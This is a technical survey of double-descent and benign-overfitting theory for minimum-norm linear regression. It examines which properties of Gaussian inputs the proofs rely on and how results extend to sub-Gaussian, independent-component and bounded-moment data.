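# Data assumptions in double-descent theory: from Gaussian inputs to sub-Gaussian and fourth-moment conditions

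## Double descent, benign overfitting and what Gaussian data give a proof

Double descent and benign overfitting both concern models with enough parameters to fit their training data exactly. Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well. Statistics textbooks warn against such models because a model that reproduces every training label also reproduces the errors in the labels, and so should predict new cases badly. Since about 2017, theorists have tried to explain the good predictions by studying linear regression, the simplest setting where the same thing happens, and many of their proofs assume Gaussian (normal) inputs. Real inputs are rarely Gaussian. Whether the theorems hold without that assumption depends on which properties of the Gaussian distribution the proofs use.

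### Fitting n samples with p features

In a linear regression problem, each of the n samples consists of an input vector x with p features and a label y = xᵀβ + ε. The coefficient vector β is unknown, and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². The inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ]. X is the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and y is the vector of training labels.

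With fewer features than samples, least squares normally has one solution, and that solution leaves some training error. With p > n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest vector that fits:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Every exact solution is a linear combination of the training inputs plus a vector orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal vector adds length without changing the training predictions, so the shortest solution omits it and has the form Xᵀa. Solving XXᵀa = y for a gives the formula.

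*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard reason for studying the minimum-norm interpolator, which is that gradient descent converges to it when started from zero. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, so the coefficients never gain a component orthogonal to those inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator is also the limit of ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the coefficients, as the penalty goes to zero.

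The excess risk of an estimate is its expected squared error on a fresh input x₀, over and above the error that the true β would make. It equals E[(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)²], or (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β). Putting y = Xβ + ε into the formula for β̂ gives

β̂ − β = −Πβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Π is the projection onto the directions orthogonal to every training input. Averaging over the noise removes the cross term and leaves

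excess risk = βᵀΠΣΠβ + (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Here Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance, and Σ̂⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ̂ on the span of the training inputs and is zero on directions orthogonal to that span. The first term is the bias, the error from the part of the signal orthogonal to every training input. The second is the variance, the error from fitting the coefficients to label noise.

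The algebra so far uses only the covariance of x, so it doesn't need Gaussian inputs. The rest of the distribution matters when a proof has to establish how Π and Σ̂⁺ behave for a random X.

### A curve and a limit

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They plotted test error against the number of parameters and found that it falls, climbs to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where an exact fit to the training data first becomes possible, and then falls again. In one example, they trained a weighted sum of N random waves on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the curve itself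 back another three decades, at least to the physicist Manfred Opper.

In linear regression the peak comes from the variance. When p is close to n, the random matrix X is nearly square and therefore usually close to singular in at least one direction. Inverting it greatly amplifies the label noise in that direction. For Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) proved in *Two models of double descent for weak features* that the expected risk is infinite for every p from n − 1 to n + 1.

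Past the threshold, the variance falls as p grows. Hastie and colleagues explain this by comparing two exact fits to the same labels, one of which uses more columns of X. The extra columns let the solution spread the fit over more coefficients, so its norm generally shrinks and the noise adds less to the variance. The bias rises with p when the model already contains all the relevant features, because the n training inputs span a shrinking share of the p-dimensional space.

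Double descent describes the shape of the risk curve as p varies. Benign overfitting means that, along a sequence of problems with growing n, the interpolator fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still goes to zero. A problem can show double descent without benign overfitting. With identity covariance and a model that includes every relevant feature, the risk peaks at p = n and descends on the other side, but Hastie and colleagues show that as p/n grows without bound it tends to ‖β‖², the risk of predicting zero for every input.

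Whether overfitting is benign depends on the covariance of the input. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found that the input needs far more than n directions of low variance, where the interpolator can put the label noise without much effect on its predictions. The bias must also vanish, and this opposing condition requires the total variance of the input to be small compared with n. The variance term links benign overfitting to double descent. For a fixed X, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) equates benign minimum-norm interpolation with the disappearance of label noise from the predictions. In its experiments on synthetic and real data, the measure of this noise and the test error peak together, and a small ridge penalty flattens both peaks.

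### Five things a Gaussian input supplies

Any input with an invertible covariance has the form x = Σ^(1/2) z, where the whitened input z has identity covariance. If x is Gaussian, then z is a standard Gaussian vector, and a proof can use at least five of its properties.

Rotation invariance means that Uz has the same distribution as z for every rotation U, so a proof can rotate a fixed vector to any convenient direction. For example, when Σ is the identity, the bias is βᵀΠβ, and its average does not depend on the direction of β. We can therefore point β along each coordinate axis in turn and take the mean, which gives ‖β‖² tr(Π)/p. Since Π has rank p − n, this equals ‖β‖²(1 − n/p).

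Applying a rotation across the samples also leaves the distribution of a Gaussian data matrix unchanged, which helps with the noise. Barzilai and Shamir (2026, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*) start from the fact that for Gaussian inputs any fixed linear combination Xᵀλ of the training inputs has the distribution of a single input scaled by ‖λ‖. Kur and Pathak (2026, *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*) use the same symmetry to treat a fixed noise vector as if it pointed in a random direction.

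Jointly Gaussian coordinates that are uncorrelated are also independent, so a proof can treat some of them as noise when analyzing the rest. Belkin and colleagues fit only p of the D features that determine the label. The omitted features are uncorrelated with the fitted ones, and therefore independent of them, so they act exactly like additional label noise. This step fails for a vector drawn uniformly from a sphere. Its coordinates are also uncorrelated, but its length is fixed, so the omitted part must be small when the fitted part is large.

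For Gaussian inputs, the covariance alone determines the fourth moments exactly. The whitened input has E[zᵢ⁴] = 3 and E[zᵢ²zⱼ²] = 1 for distinct i and j, and the same pairing rule gives every other fourth-order average. A proof needs these moments when it squares a quantity that is quadratic in x. For example, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients one sample at a time, multiplies its current error by I − ηxxᵀ at each step, where η is the step size. The covariance of the error after one step therefore involves averages of products of four entries of x, which the fourth-moment operator collects. With Gaussian inputs, the recursion from one step to the next is exact.

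Lipschitz concentration applies to functions f whose slope is at most L. For a standard Gaussian vector z, the probability that f(z) lies further than t from its mean is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)), which does not depend on the dimension p. This bound can extend a proof about the average input to nearly every input. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) apply Lipschitz concentration to a trained neural network with two output classes. The network's margin on an example is its output times the correct label, so a negative margin is a mistake. They show that if the average margin on clean data is large relative to the size of the weights, mistakes on clean data are exponentially rare.

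Finally, Gaussian data let a proof use comparison theorems for random optimisation problems. The convex Gaussian min–max theorem replaces a problem containing a whole Gaussian matrix with one that contains only two Gaussian vectors and has nearly the same optimal value. It is useful when the interpolator has no formula, as happens when "shortest" refers to a norm other than the Euclidean one. Kur and Pathak note that the sharp results for such norms had relied crucially on this theorem. Their own proof doesn't use it but still needs Gaussian inputs.

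By Maxwell's theorem, a rotation-invariant random vector with independent coordinates must be Gaussian. A proof for non-Gaussian data therefore has to give up rotation invariance, independence or both. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) starts with assumptions on the features that look general, notes that by Maxwell's theorem they force the features to be Gaussian, and then relaxes those assumptions.

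### Weaker classes of data

The table lists the classes that most often replace the Gaussian. The definitions of the sub-Gaussian classes follow Vershynin's standard textbook, *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025), and the definition of strong log-concavity follows Frei and colleagues. In the table, g is a standard Gaussian vector and eⱼ is the j-th coordinate vector.

| Class | Condition | A member | A non-member |
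|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere | Length exactly √p, all directions equally likely | √p · g/‖g‖ | A vector of p independent random signs: right length, but only 2^p possible directions |
| Sub-Gaussian variable | The probability of exceeding t in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−t²/K²), for every t ≥ 0 | A random sign | An exponential variable |
| Sub-Gaussian vector | The projection on every unit vector is sub-Gaussian, with the same K | Uniform on the sphere of radius √p | √p · eⱼ with j random, if K may not grow with p |
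| Independent sub-Gaussian coordinates | Coordinates independent, each sub-Gaussian with the same K | A vector of random signs | Uniform on the sphere |
| Strongly log-concave | Density exp(−U), with the curvature of U at least λ > 0 in every direction | A Gaussian with invertible covariance | A vector of random signs, which has no density |
| Bounded kurtosis | E[(xᵀv)⁴] ≤ C (E[(xᵀv)²])² for every v | Independent Student t coordinates with 5 degrees of freedom | The same with 3 degrees of freedom |

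The sphere is the closest of these to the Gaussian. A Gaussian vector in high dimension has length close to √p with high probability, and Vershynin shows that one-dimensional projections of the sphere of that radius converge to a normal distribution. The uniform distribution on the sphere is rotation invariant, like the Gaussian, but its coordinates are not independent. The independent-component model, x = Σ^(1/2) z, keeps the coordinates of z independent but gives up rotation invariance. Bartlett and colleagues assume this model with sub-Gaussian coordinates in z, and jointly Gaussian data satisfy all their assumptions as long as Σ has rank above n.

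The phrase "with the same K" matters because any bounded vector is sub-Gaussian for some K, so without control over K the condition rules out almost nothing in high dimension. For example, the vector √p · eⱼ, with j uniform on {1, …, p}, has identity covariance and takes only p values, but its smallest possible K grows like √(p/log p). The kurtosis of its coordinates also grows with p, since each coordinate equals √p with probability 1/p and is otherwise zero, which gives a second moment of 1 and a fourth moment of p.

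For mean-zero inputs on a common scale, the classes defined by tails form a chain:

strongly log-concave ⇒ Lipschitz concentration ⇒ sub-Gaussian vector ⇒ bounded kurtosis.

If a vector is strongly log-concave with parameter λ, any L-Lipschitz function of it satisfies the Gaussian concentration bound with exponent −λt²/(2L²), so λ acts like an inverse variance. Frei and colleagues added strong log-concavity to an earlier model of sub-Gaussian clusters to get this bound. The bound implies that the vector is sub-Gaussian, because projection onto a unit vector is 1-Lipschitz. Sub-Gaussianity in turn bounds the fourth moment, which is at most a constant times K⁴ for a variable with sub-Gaussian norm K.

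That last step holds when K is comparable to the standard deviation, but it can fail when K is much larger. For example, a variable that equals 1 or −1 with probability q/2 each, and zero otherwise, is bounded by 1, so its K stays bounded as q shrinks, but its kurtosis is 1/q. Theorems therefore tend to put the sub-Gaussian assumption on the whitened input z and not on x.

None of the arrows reverses. The uniform distribution on the sphere has Lipschitz concentration but no density in p-dimensional space, so it cannot be log-concave. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has kurtosis 9, while the probability of a value beyond t decays only like t⁻⁵. Bounded kurtosis thus lets in polynomial tails, which every sub-Gaussian condition shuts out. (Hypercontractivity is a related moment bound for polynomials of the input.)

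A sub-Gaussian vector can fail Lipschitz concentration even when its coordinates are bounded and independent. A vector of p random signs is an example. The function to consider is its distance to the nearest sign vector whose entries sum to zero or less. This function has slope at most 1, and it is zero for about half of all sign vectors. The others typically have a sum of order √p. Reducing such a sum to zero takes on the order of √p sign flips, each of which changes one coordinate by 2, so the distance is of order p^(1/4). The function's spread therefore grows with the dimension, which Lipschitz concentration rules out.

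Independence of the coordinates is a separate assumption from the tail conditions in the chain. Independent coordinates can have polynomial tails, and a vector with Gaussian-like tails in every direction can have dependent coordinates. A theorem for "sub-Gaussian data" may or may not assume independence, and the two versions cover quite different data.

### What to ask of a theorem without Gaussian data

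Extensions beyond the Gaussian case differ in which Gaussian property the original proof used, what weaker condition replaced it, and how much was lost. Hastie and colleagues replace Gaussian entries with independent entries that have slightly more than four finite moments. The limiting risk curve stays the same, but the result is no longer exact at finite n and p. Other extensions may introduce an unspecified constant, or lose a high-probability guarantee or a matching lower bound. Sometimes the theorem no longer holds. Earlier work had proved benign overfitting with Gaussian inputs for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, but Barzilai and Shamir show that its excess risk can grow at least as fast as log n when the inputs are suitably scaled random signs.

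## Exact risk curves: from Gaussian entries to independent entries with bounded moments

For standard Gaussian inputs, the double-descent curve has a formula that holds exactly at every n and p. Belkin and colleagues derived it for a linear model with noise variance σ². When the model includes all the relevant features, the expected excess risk is

- σ² p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,
- infinite for p from n − 1 to n + 1,
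- ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

Hastie and colleagues obtained the same curve for a much wider class of inputs, but only in the limit of large n and p. The distance from one training input to the span of the others explains both results.

### Where the Gaussian formula comes from

Above the threshold, the bias is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), by rotation invariance and the averaging argument described earlier. The variance is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ equals 1/dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from the i-th training input to the span of the other n − 1. If an input lies close to that span, the interpolator needs large coefficients to fit that input's noisy label.

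The other inputs leave k = p − n + 1 directions free. By rotation invariance, the part of xᵢ in those directions is a standard Gaussian vector of dimension k, and dᵢ² is a sum of k squared standard normals. Such a sum has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(k − 2) when k is at least 3. The n diagonal entries therefore add up to n/(p − n − 1) on average. (Statisticians call XXᵀ a Wishart matrix, and this is the trace of its mean inverse.)

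Below the threshold, the training inputs span every direction, so there is no bias. The variance is σ² tr((XᵀX)⁻¹). The p columns of X are Gaussian vectors of dimension n, so the same calculation applies with n and p swapped and gives σ² p/(n − p − 1).

When p is n − 1, n or n + 1, the chi-squared variable has only one or two degrees of freedom, so it falls close to zero often enough that its reciprocal has an infinite mean. Any single training set still gives a finite risk with probability one. The infinite average comes from rare, nearly singular training sets.

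The table gives the formula's values for n = 100 and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1. The last column gives the limit that Hastie and colleagues found, evaluated at the same ratio p/n.

| p | Bias | Variance | Exact excess risk | Large-sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.020 | 1.020 | 1.000 |
| 110 | 0.091 | 11.111 | 11.202 | 10.091 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 1.010 | 1.510 | 1.500 |
| 1000 | 0.900 | 0.111 | 1.011 | 1.011 |

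The limit is within 2% of the exact value except at p = 110, close to the threshold, where it is 10% too low.

Predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of exactly 1 here, so interpolation never does better at this noise level. If the signal is stronger, with ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, the limiting risk of interpolation drops below that of predicting zero once p exceeds 1.25n, and it reaches a local minimum of about 3.5 near p = 1.8n. The lowest risk on the whole curve is still at small p/n, where ordinary least squares has many samples per coefficient.

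The second descent can end lower than the first only if the smaller models miss part of the signal. Belkin and colleagues produce this effect by fitting p features chosen at random from D. With D = 100, n = 40, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1/25, the excess risk is 1 with no features, rises to the peak, and then falls to about 0.63 with all 100. In general, the full model is best whenever ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). This result depends on choosing features at random. If an analyst knew which coefficients were largest and added those features first, the best p would be no greater than n.

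All these figures are averages over training sets. Belkin and colleagues also bound the risk for a single training set, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in n when p/n stays away from 1. But the constants are so poor that, at p = 2n, even a guarantee that allows the variance to be off by a factor of about three is vacuous until n passes 10,000.

### Replacing the Gaussian entries

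Hastie and colleagues use the independent-component model, x = Σ^(1/2) z. They let n and p grow together with p/n tending to a constant γ, a regime known as proportional asymptotics. For identity covariance and identically distributed entries, the excess risk converges almost surely to

- σ² γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,
- ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

These are the Gaussian formulas without the −1 in the denominators, which no longer matters when p − n is large.

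The distance dᵢ shows why the entries need not be Gaussian. Its square is dᵢ² = xᵢᵀPᵢxᵢ, where Pᵢ is the projection onto the k directions orthogonal to the other inputs. Since xᵢ is independent of Pᵢ and has identity covariance, dᵢ² has mean k whatever the distribution of xᵢ. If the entries of xᵢ are also independent, with fourth moment κ, then the variance of dᵢ² is at most k times the larger of 2 and κ − 1. The standard deviation is therefore of order √k, which is small compared with k, so dᵢ² is usually close to k and the diagonal entry 1/dᵢ² is usually close to 1/k. The n diagonal entries sum to roughly n/(p − n + 1), which tends to 1/(γ − 1).

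This argument requires the entries to be independent, not just uncorrelated. In elliptical data, for example, all the coordinates of xᵢ share a random length factor. That factor multiplies dᵢ² and does not average out as p grows, so the formulas fail.

The Gaussian formulas no longer hold exactly at finite n when the entries are not Gaussian. For example, a single training input made of p random signs has squared length exactly p, so the variance is σ²/p, whereas the Gaussian formula gives σ²/(p − 2). With p = 3 the Gaussian variance is three times as large, and with p = 1,000 the two differ by 0.2%. Random signs also never give an infinite expected risk, because there are only finitely many sign matrices and each has a finite pseudoinverse.

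The Gaussian formula for the expected bias also holds for some non-Gaussian entries, because the proof needs only sign flips and exchanges of columns, not all rotations. Suppose the entries of X are independent and identically distributed, with a distribution symmetric about zero. Then flipping the sign of a column or exchanging two columns leaves the distribution of X unchanged. The sign-flip symmetry makes the off-diagonal entries of E[Π] zero, and the exchange symmetry makes its diagonal entries equal. So if X has rank n with probability one, the expected bias is exactly ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), as in the Gaussian case.

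*On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) shows that the peak doesn't depend on Gaussian inputs either. The mean of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the mean, so E[1/dᵢ²] is at least 1/k. If the samples are independent, have identity covariance, and are linearly independent with probability one, the expected variance is therefore at least σ² n/(p − n + 1), which equals σ²n at p = n.

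### General covariance

When Σ is not the identity, the risk also depends on how the coefficient errors line up with the high-variance directions of the input. To handle this, random matrix theory replaces the resolvent, the random matrix (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, with a fixed matrix built from Σ. *Ridge Regression* (2019) uses a calculus of such replacements, called deterministic equivalents. Two sequences of matrices A and B are equivalent if tr(C(A − B)) tends to zero almost surely for every sequence of fixed matrices C whose singular values have a bounded sum. The resolvent is equivalent to (cΣ + λI)⁻¹, where the number c depends only on λ, p/n and the eigenvalues of Σ.

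Choosing C and differentiating then gives the risk. For example, C = ββᵀ gives the resolvent's quadratic form in the direction of the signal. The variance of ridge regression involves Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻², which is the derivative of λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ with respect to λ. *Mitigating multiple descents* (2022) therefore obtains an equivalent for this matrix by differentiating the equivalent of the resolvent.

Letting λ go to zero gives the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, write the resulting formulas compactly. Let λ* be the positive solution of

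tr(Σ(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹) = n,

and let T = tr(Σ²(Σ + λ*I)⁻²). The predicted risk for p > n is then

- variance = σ² T/(n − T),
- bias = λ*² βᵀ(Σ + λ*I)⁻²Σβ/(1 − T/n).

An eigenvalue s of Σ contributes s/(s + λ*) to the first trace, and λ* is the value at which these fractions add up to the number of samples. Each fraction is near one when s is far above λ* and near zero when s is far below it. λ* therefore acts like a ridge penalty, although the interpolator has no explicit one. Cheng and Montanari make this precise with an equivalent problem in which the design is the fixed matrix Σ^(1/2), the ridge penalty is λ*, and the noise variance is 1/n times the sum of σ² and the excess risk. With Σ = I, the equation gives λ* = p/n − 1 and the formulas reduce to the isotropic ones.

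For example, suppose n = 100 and Σ has 80 eigenvalues equal to 3 and 160 equal to 1/3. At λ* = 1, each large eigenvalue contributes 3/4 and each small one 1/4, and the contributions sum to 100. Then T = 55 and the variance is (55/45)σ², or about 1.22σ². With identity covariance and the same p of 240, the limiting formula gives 0.71σ². The bias depends on the direction of β. It is 14% of the error from predicting zero if β lies in the high-variance directions, and 125% if β lies in the low-variance directions, in which case interpolation does worse than predicting zero even without label noise.

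The distribution of z doesn't appear in these formulas, so random signs and Gaussian entries with the same Σ give the same limiting curve, including its constants.

### How many moments each theorem needs

Hastie and colleagues prove several versions of the result, and the moment conditions differ. In the table, η is any positive number.

| Result in Hastie and colleagues | Entries of z | Conclusion |
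|---|---|---|
| Least squares below the threshold, general Σ (Proposition 2) | i.i.d., 4 moments | Limit |
| Minimum norm, Σ = I (Theorem 1) | i.i.d., 4 + η moments | Limit |
| Minimum norm, general Σ (Theorem 3) | i.i.d., 4 + η moments | Limit |
| Ridge regression, general Σ (Theorem 6) | i.i.d., 4 + η moments | Limit |
| Ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, Σ = I (Theorem 7) | i.i.d., 4 + η moments | Limit |
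| Minimum norm with some relevant features missing, Σ = I (Theorem 4) | i.i.d., 8 + η moments | Limit |
| Minimum norm, general Σ (Theorem 2) | Independent, all moments | Error at most of order n^(−1/7) |
| Ridge regression, general Σ (Theorem 5) | Independent, all moments | Error at most of order n^(−1/2), nearly |

The general-covariance theorems also require conditions on Σ. For the minimum-norm results, its eigenvalues must stay bounded above and away from zero. Earlier work by Dobriban and Wager on ridge regression assumed a bounded twelfth moment, which is considerably stronger than requiring a bounded moment of order slightly above four.

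The theorems in the last two rows need stronger moment assumptions because they bound the error at finite n, with a failure probability smaller than any chosen power of 1/n. Hastie and colleagues assume that all moments are finite to get such small probabilities, and note that a few finite moments would be enough for weaker probability bounds. However, both theorems drop the requirement that the entries of z have identical distributions.

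Even when all moments of the entries are bounded, the guaranteed error bound for the minimum-norm interpolator shrinks slowly. It is of order n^(−1/7), so n must grow 128-fold to halve it. Hastie and colleagues expect the true error to be of order n^(−1/2), so the slow rate probably comes from the proof rather than the interpolator.

### The largest and smallest eigenvalues

A finite fourth moment is a natural condition in random matrix theory, because without it the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ does not stay bounded. The largest singular value of X is at least as large as the largest absolute value among the entries of X, and when p is proportional to n, X has on the order of n² entries. If the entries follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but no finite fourth moment, the largest is of order n^(2/3) in absolute value. The largest eigenvalue of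 Σ̂ is the square of the largest singular value of X divided by n, so it grows at least like n^(1/3).

Convergence of the smallest eigenvalue requires much weaker moment assumptions. Suppose the entries of X are i.i.d. with mean zero and variance one, and p/n tends to γ < 1. Bai and Yin showed that, if the entries have a finite fourth moment, the smallest singular value of X divided by √n converges almost surely to 1 − √γ. Tikhomirov (2014), in *The limit of the smallest singular value of random matrices*, proved the same limit with no moment assumption beyond finite variance.

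Large entries affect the two ends of the spectrum differently because ‖Xv‖² is a sum of the squares (xᵢᵀv)². One huge term can make the sum large, but the sum is small only if nearly all its terms are small, since an outlier in one row can't cancel the contributions of the others.

Tikhomirov's proof truncates the entries at a fixed level M, recentres them and applies the Bai–Yin theorem to the resulting bounded matrix. The discarded part is harder to control because a few outliers may give it a huge norm. Tikhomirov therefore measures its effect on each vector v after deleting a small fraction of the rows, chosen according to v. With high probability this modified size is of order √n for all v simultaneously, which is enough to show that the truncation hardly changes the smallest singular value.

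The variance depends on reciprocals of eigenvalues, so it is most sensitive to the small ones. Below the threshold, it equals σ² p/n times the average reciprocal eigenvalue of ZᵀZ/n, where Z is the matrix of whitened inputs; the covariance Σ cancels. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limiting distribution of these eigenvalues, and Tikhomirov notes that this law too requires only two moments. Since the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, the average reciprocal converges, and the variance tends to σ² γ/(1 − γ). So i.i.d. entries with finite variance are enough, two moments fewer than Hastie and colleagues assume for the same limit. With identity covariance, applying the argument to the transpose of X gives σ²/(γ − 1) above the threshold. The argument doesn't cover the bias, which depends on the directions the training inputs span as well as on the eigenvalues.

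Even heavier tails increase the smallest singular value. *The smallest singular value for rectangular random matrices with Lévy entries* (Han, 2024) considers symmetric entries whose tails decay like t^(−α) with α below 2, so the variance is infinite. The smallest singular value is then of order n^(1/α), up to logarithmic factors, which is larger than √n. Such inputs have no covariance matrix, so the excess risk defined here does not apply to them, but the result confirms that heavy upper tails do not make X close to singular.

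X is close to singular when p is near n. As γ tends to 1, the limit 1 − √γ goes to zero and the variance diverges. At p = n, Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, showed that n times the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ has the same limiting distribution for all i.i.d. entries with enough finite moments, including Gaussian ones. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore typically of order 1/n, and its reciprocal alone adds a term of order σ²n to the variance. This term stays random however large n is, so the risk for a single training set doesn't converge to a fixed curve at p = n as it does elsewhere.

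Away from the threshold, the risk concentrates, but *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) studies how likely the realised risk is to depart from the Marchenko–Pastur prediction and finds that small positive eigenvalues can dominate the upper tail. A fixed ridge penalty removes this problem because, for an eigenvalue u, it replaces 1/u, which is unbounded near u = 0, with bounded functions such as 1/(u + λ).

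### Beyond proportional dimensions

The theorems of Hastie and colleagues require p/n to stay bounded, and their finite-sample errors are additive. Both restrictions matter for benign overfitting, where p is often far larger than n and the excess risk goes to zero, so an additive error of order n^(−1/7) can be larger than the risk it approximates.

Cheng and Montanari prove that the formulas in λ* are accurate to within a multiplicative factor close to one, and they allow p to be infinite. With a ridge penalty λ, the equation for λ* becomes tr(Σ(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹) = n(1 − λ/λ*), and the expressions for bias and variance keep the same form.

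The tradeoff is a stronger assumption on the tails. The whitened input z must either have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates or satisfy convex concentration, which means that every convex function of z with slope at most 1 has Gaussian-type tails around its mean. Vectors with independent bounded coordinates and strongly log-concave vectors both have this property. Random signs therefore qualify. They fail Lipschitz concentration, but the distance function used to show this is not convex.

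Both alternatives imply the Hanson–Wright inequality, which controls quadratic forms by bounding the probability that xᵀMx differs from its mean tr(ΣM) by more than t. For moderate t the bound decays like exp(−ct²/‖Σ^(1/2)MΣ^(1/2)‖_F²), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and for large t it decays exponentially in t. This sharpens the variance calculation for dᵢ² above. Convex concentration can hold for dependent coordinates, so independence is not always necessary, but some condition must replace it. Cheng and Montanari leave open how ridge regression behaves for inputs that don't satisfy the Hanson–Wright inequality.

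In the proportional regime with a fixed ridge penalty, the relative error is of order 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias, up to logarithms and an arbitrarily small power of n. Hastie and colleagues had informally suggested that 1/√n was the best possible rate for both. Cheng and Montanari attribute the faster rate for the variance to correlations between eigenvalues, which make averages over the whole spectrum fluctuate less than averages of independent quantities.

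The minimum-norm interpolator is harder to analyze because the proof has to let the penalty go to zero while controlling the smallest eigenvalue. The theorem for the proportional regime again assumes i.i.d. sub-Gaussian coordinates. Above the threshold, its bounds on the relative error are of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. Halving the bias bound would require about 270 million times as many samples, but Cheng and Montanari don't believe these exponents are tight. In their simulations with Gaussian inputs, the formulas are accurate at moderate n, including in cases the theorems don't cover.

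Explicit constants let us calculate how far a given covariance is from benign overfitting. Suppose the eigenvalues of Σ are i^(−α) for i = 1, 2, …, with α > 1, and the ridge penalty is a small multiple of n^(−α). The bias goes to zero for suitable signals, but the variance tends to a constant, which approaches σ²(α − 1) as the multiple shrinks. In this limit, fitting the noise adds as much to the test error as the noise in a fresh label when α = 2, and a tenth as much when α = 1.1. The variance vanishes only at the boundary α = 1, with a logarithmic factor to keep the sum of the eigenvalues finite. Even there it decays very slowly. For eigenvalues 1/(i(1 + log i)²) and a small penalty, the leading term is about σ²/log n, which is still 7% of σ² at a million samples.

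The guarantees also limit how flat the spectrum can be. For polynomially decaying eigenvalues, the variance approximation with a well-chosen penalty allows the sum of the tail eigenvalues to be up to about n^1.32 times the largest of them. For the bias, the limit is about n^1.16. These guarantees do not cover covariances with much longer flat tails, which are among the most favourable for benign overfitting.

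Some recent work extends exact risk theory without weakening the conditions on the inputs. *The φ Curve* (2025) derives equivalents for the norm of the ridge estimator, so test risk can be plotted against norm instead of the number of parameters. *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy* (2026) gives exact risks when the label noise has infinite variance, but it excludes heavy-tailed inputs, which would need tools beyond the convex Gaussian min–max theorem.

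## Minimum-norm regression with independent sub-Gaussian components

Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator up to constant factors, rather than deriving an exact risk curve. In exchange, their main theorem assumes no fixed relation between n and p, allows eigenvalues of Σ arbitrarily close to zero, and covers infinitely many features, so one can use it to work out which covariances make overfitting benign. The proof uses two properties that Gaussian inputs have, independent principal components and light tails.

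### The five assumptions

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, with eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …. The dimension may be infinite as long as the eigenvalues have a finite sum. The theorem assumes that

1. x and y have mean zero;
2. the rescaled principal components xᵀvᵢ/√λᵢ are independent of one another and sub-Gaussian, all with the same scale σₓ;
3. given x, the label noise has variance at least σ²;
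4. given x, the label noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ_y;
5. with probability one, the n training inputs remain linearly independent after we remove their components along any single eigenvector.

The factors σ² in the lower bounds and σ_y² in the upper bounds come from the noise assumptions. These assumptions also require the noise to have mean zero at every x, so the mean label given x must be linear in x.

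Assuming independent principal components differs slightly from assuming x = Σ^(1/2) z with independent coordinates in z, as Hastie and colleagues do. The two assumptions agree for Gaussian data, by rotation invariance, but can differ for random signs. If z₁ and z₂ are independent random signs, then z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are uncorrelated but dependent, because exactly one of them is zero. So if Σ has different eigenvalues along these two directions, the input fits the model of Hastie and colleagues but violates the second assumption here.

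The linear-independence assumption makes the matrices in the proof invertible, and it requires Σ to have more than n nonzero eigenvalues. Taken literally, it also excludes random-sign components in any finite dimension, since two training inputs can be identical. When p is much larger than n, the chance of this is negligible.

### Effective ranks and the cutoff

Write Sₖ for the sum of the eigenvalues after the first k, and Qₖ for the sum of their squares. The effective ranks are

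rₖ = Sₖ/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = Sₖ²/Qₖ.

Both rₖ and Rₖ estimate how many directions of comparable variance remain after the top k. If the m remaining nonzero eigenvalues are equal, both ranks equal m. In general rₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ rₖ², and a single large eigenvalue lowers rₖ much more than Rₖ. For example, one eigenvalue equal to 1 and 10,000 equal to 0.01 give r₀ = 101 but R₀ ≈ 5,100.

Statisticians had already used r₀ as an "effective rank" in covariance estimation, and *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) identifies Rₖ as a truncated form of the stable rank from asymptotic geometric analysis. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) defines counterparts for other norms that reduce to rₖ and Rₖ, up to constants, in the Euclidean case.

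The cutoff k* is the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b > 1 is a constant that depends only on σₓ. If no k qualifies, k* is infinite. R* is the value of Rₖ at k = k*.

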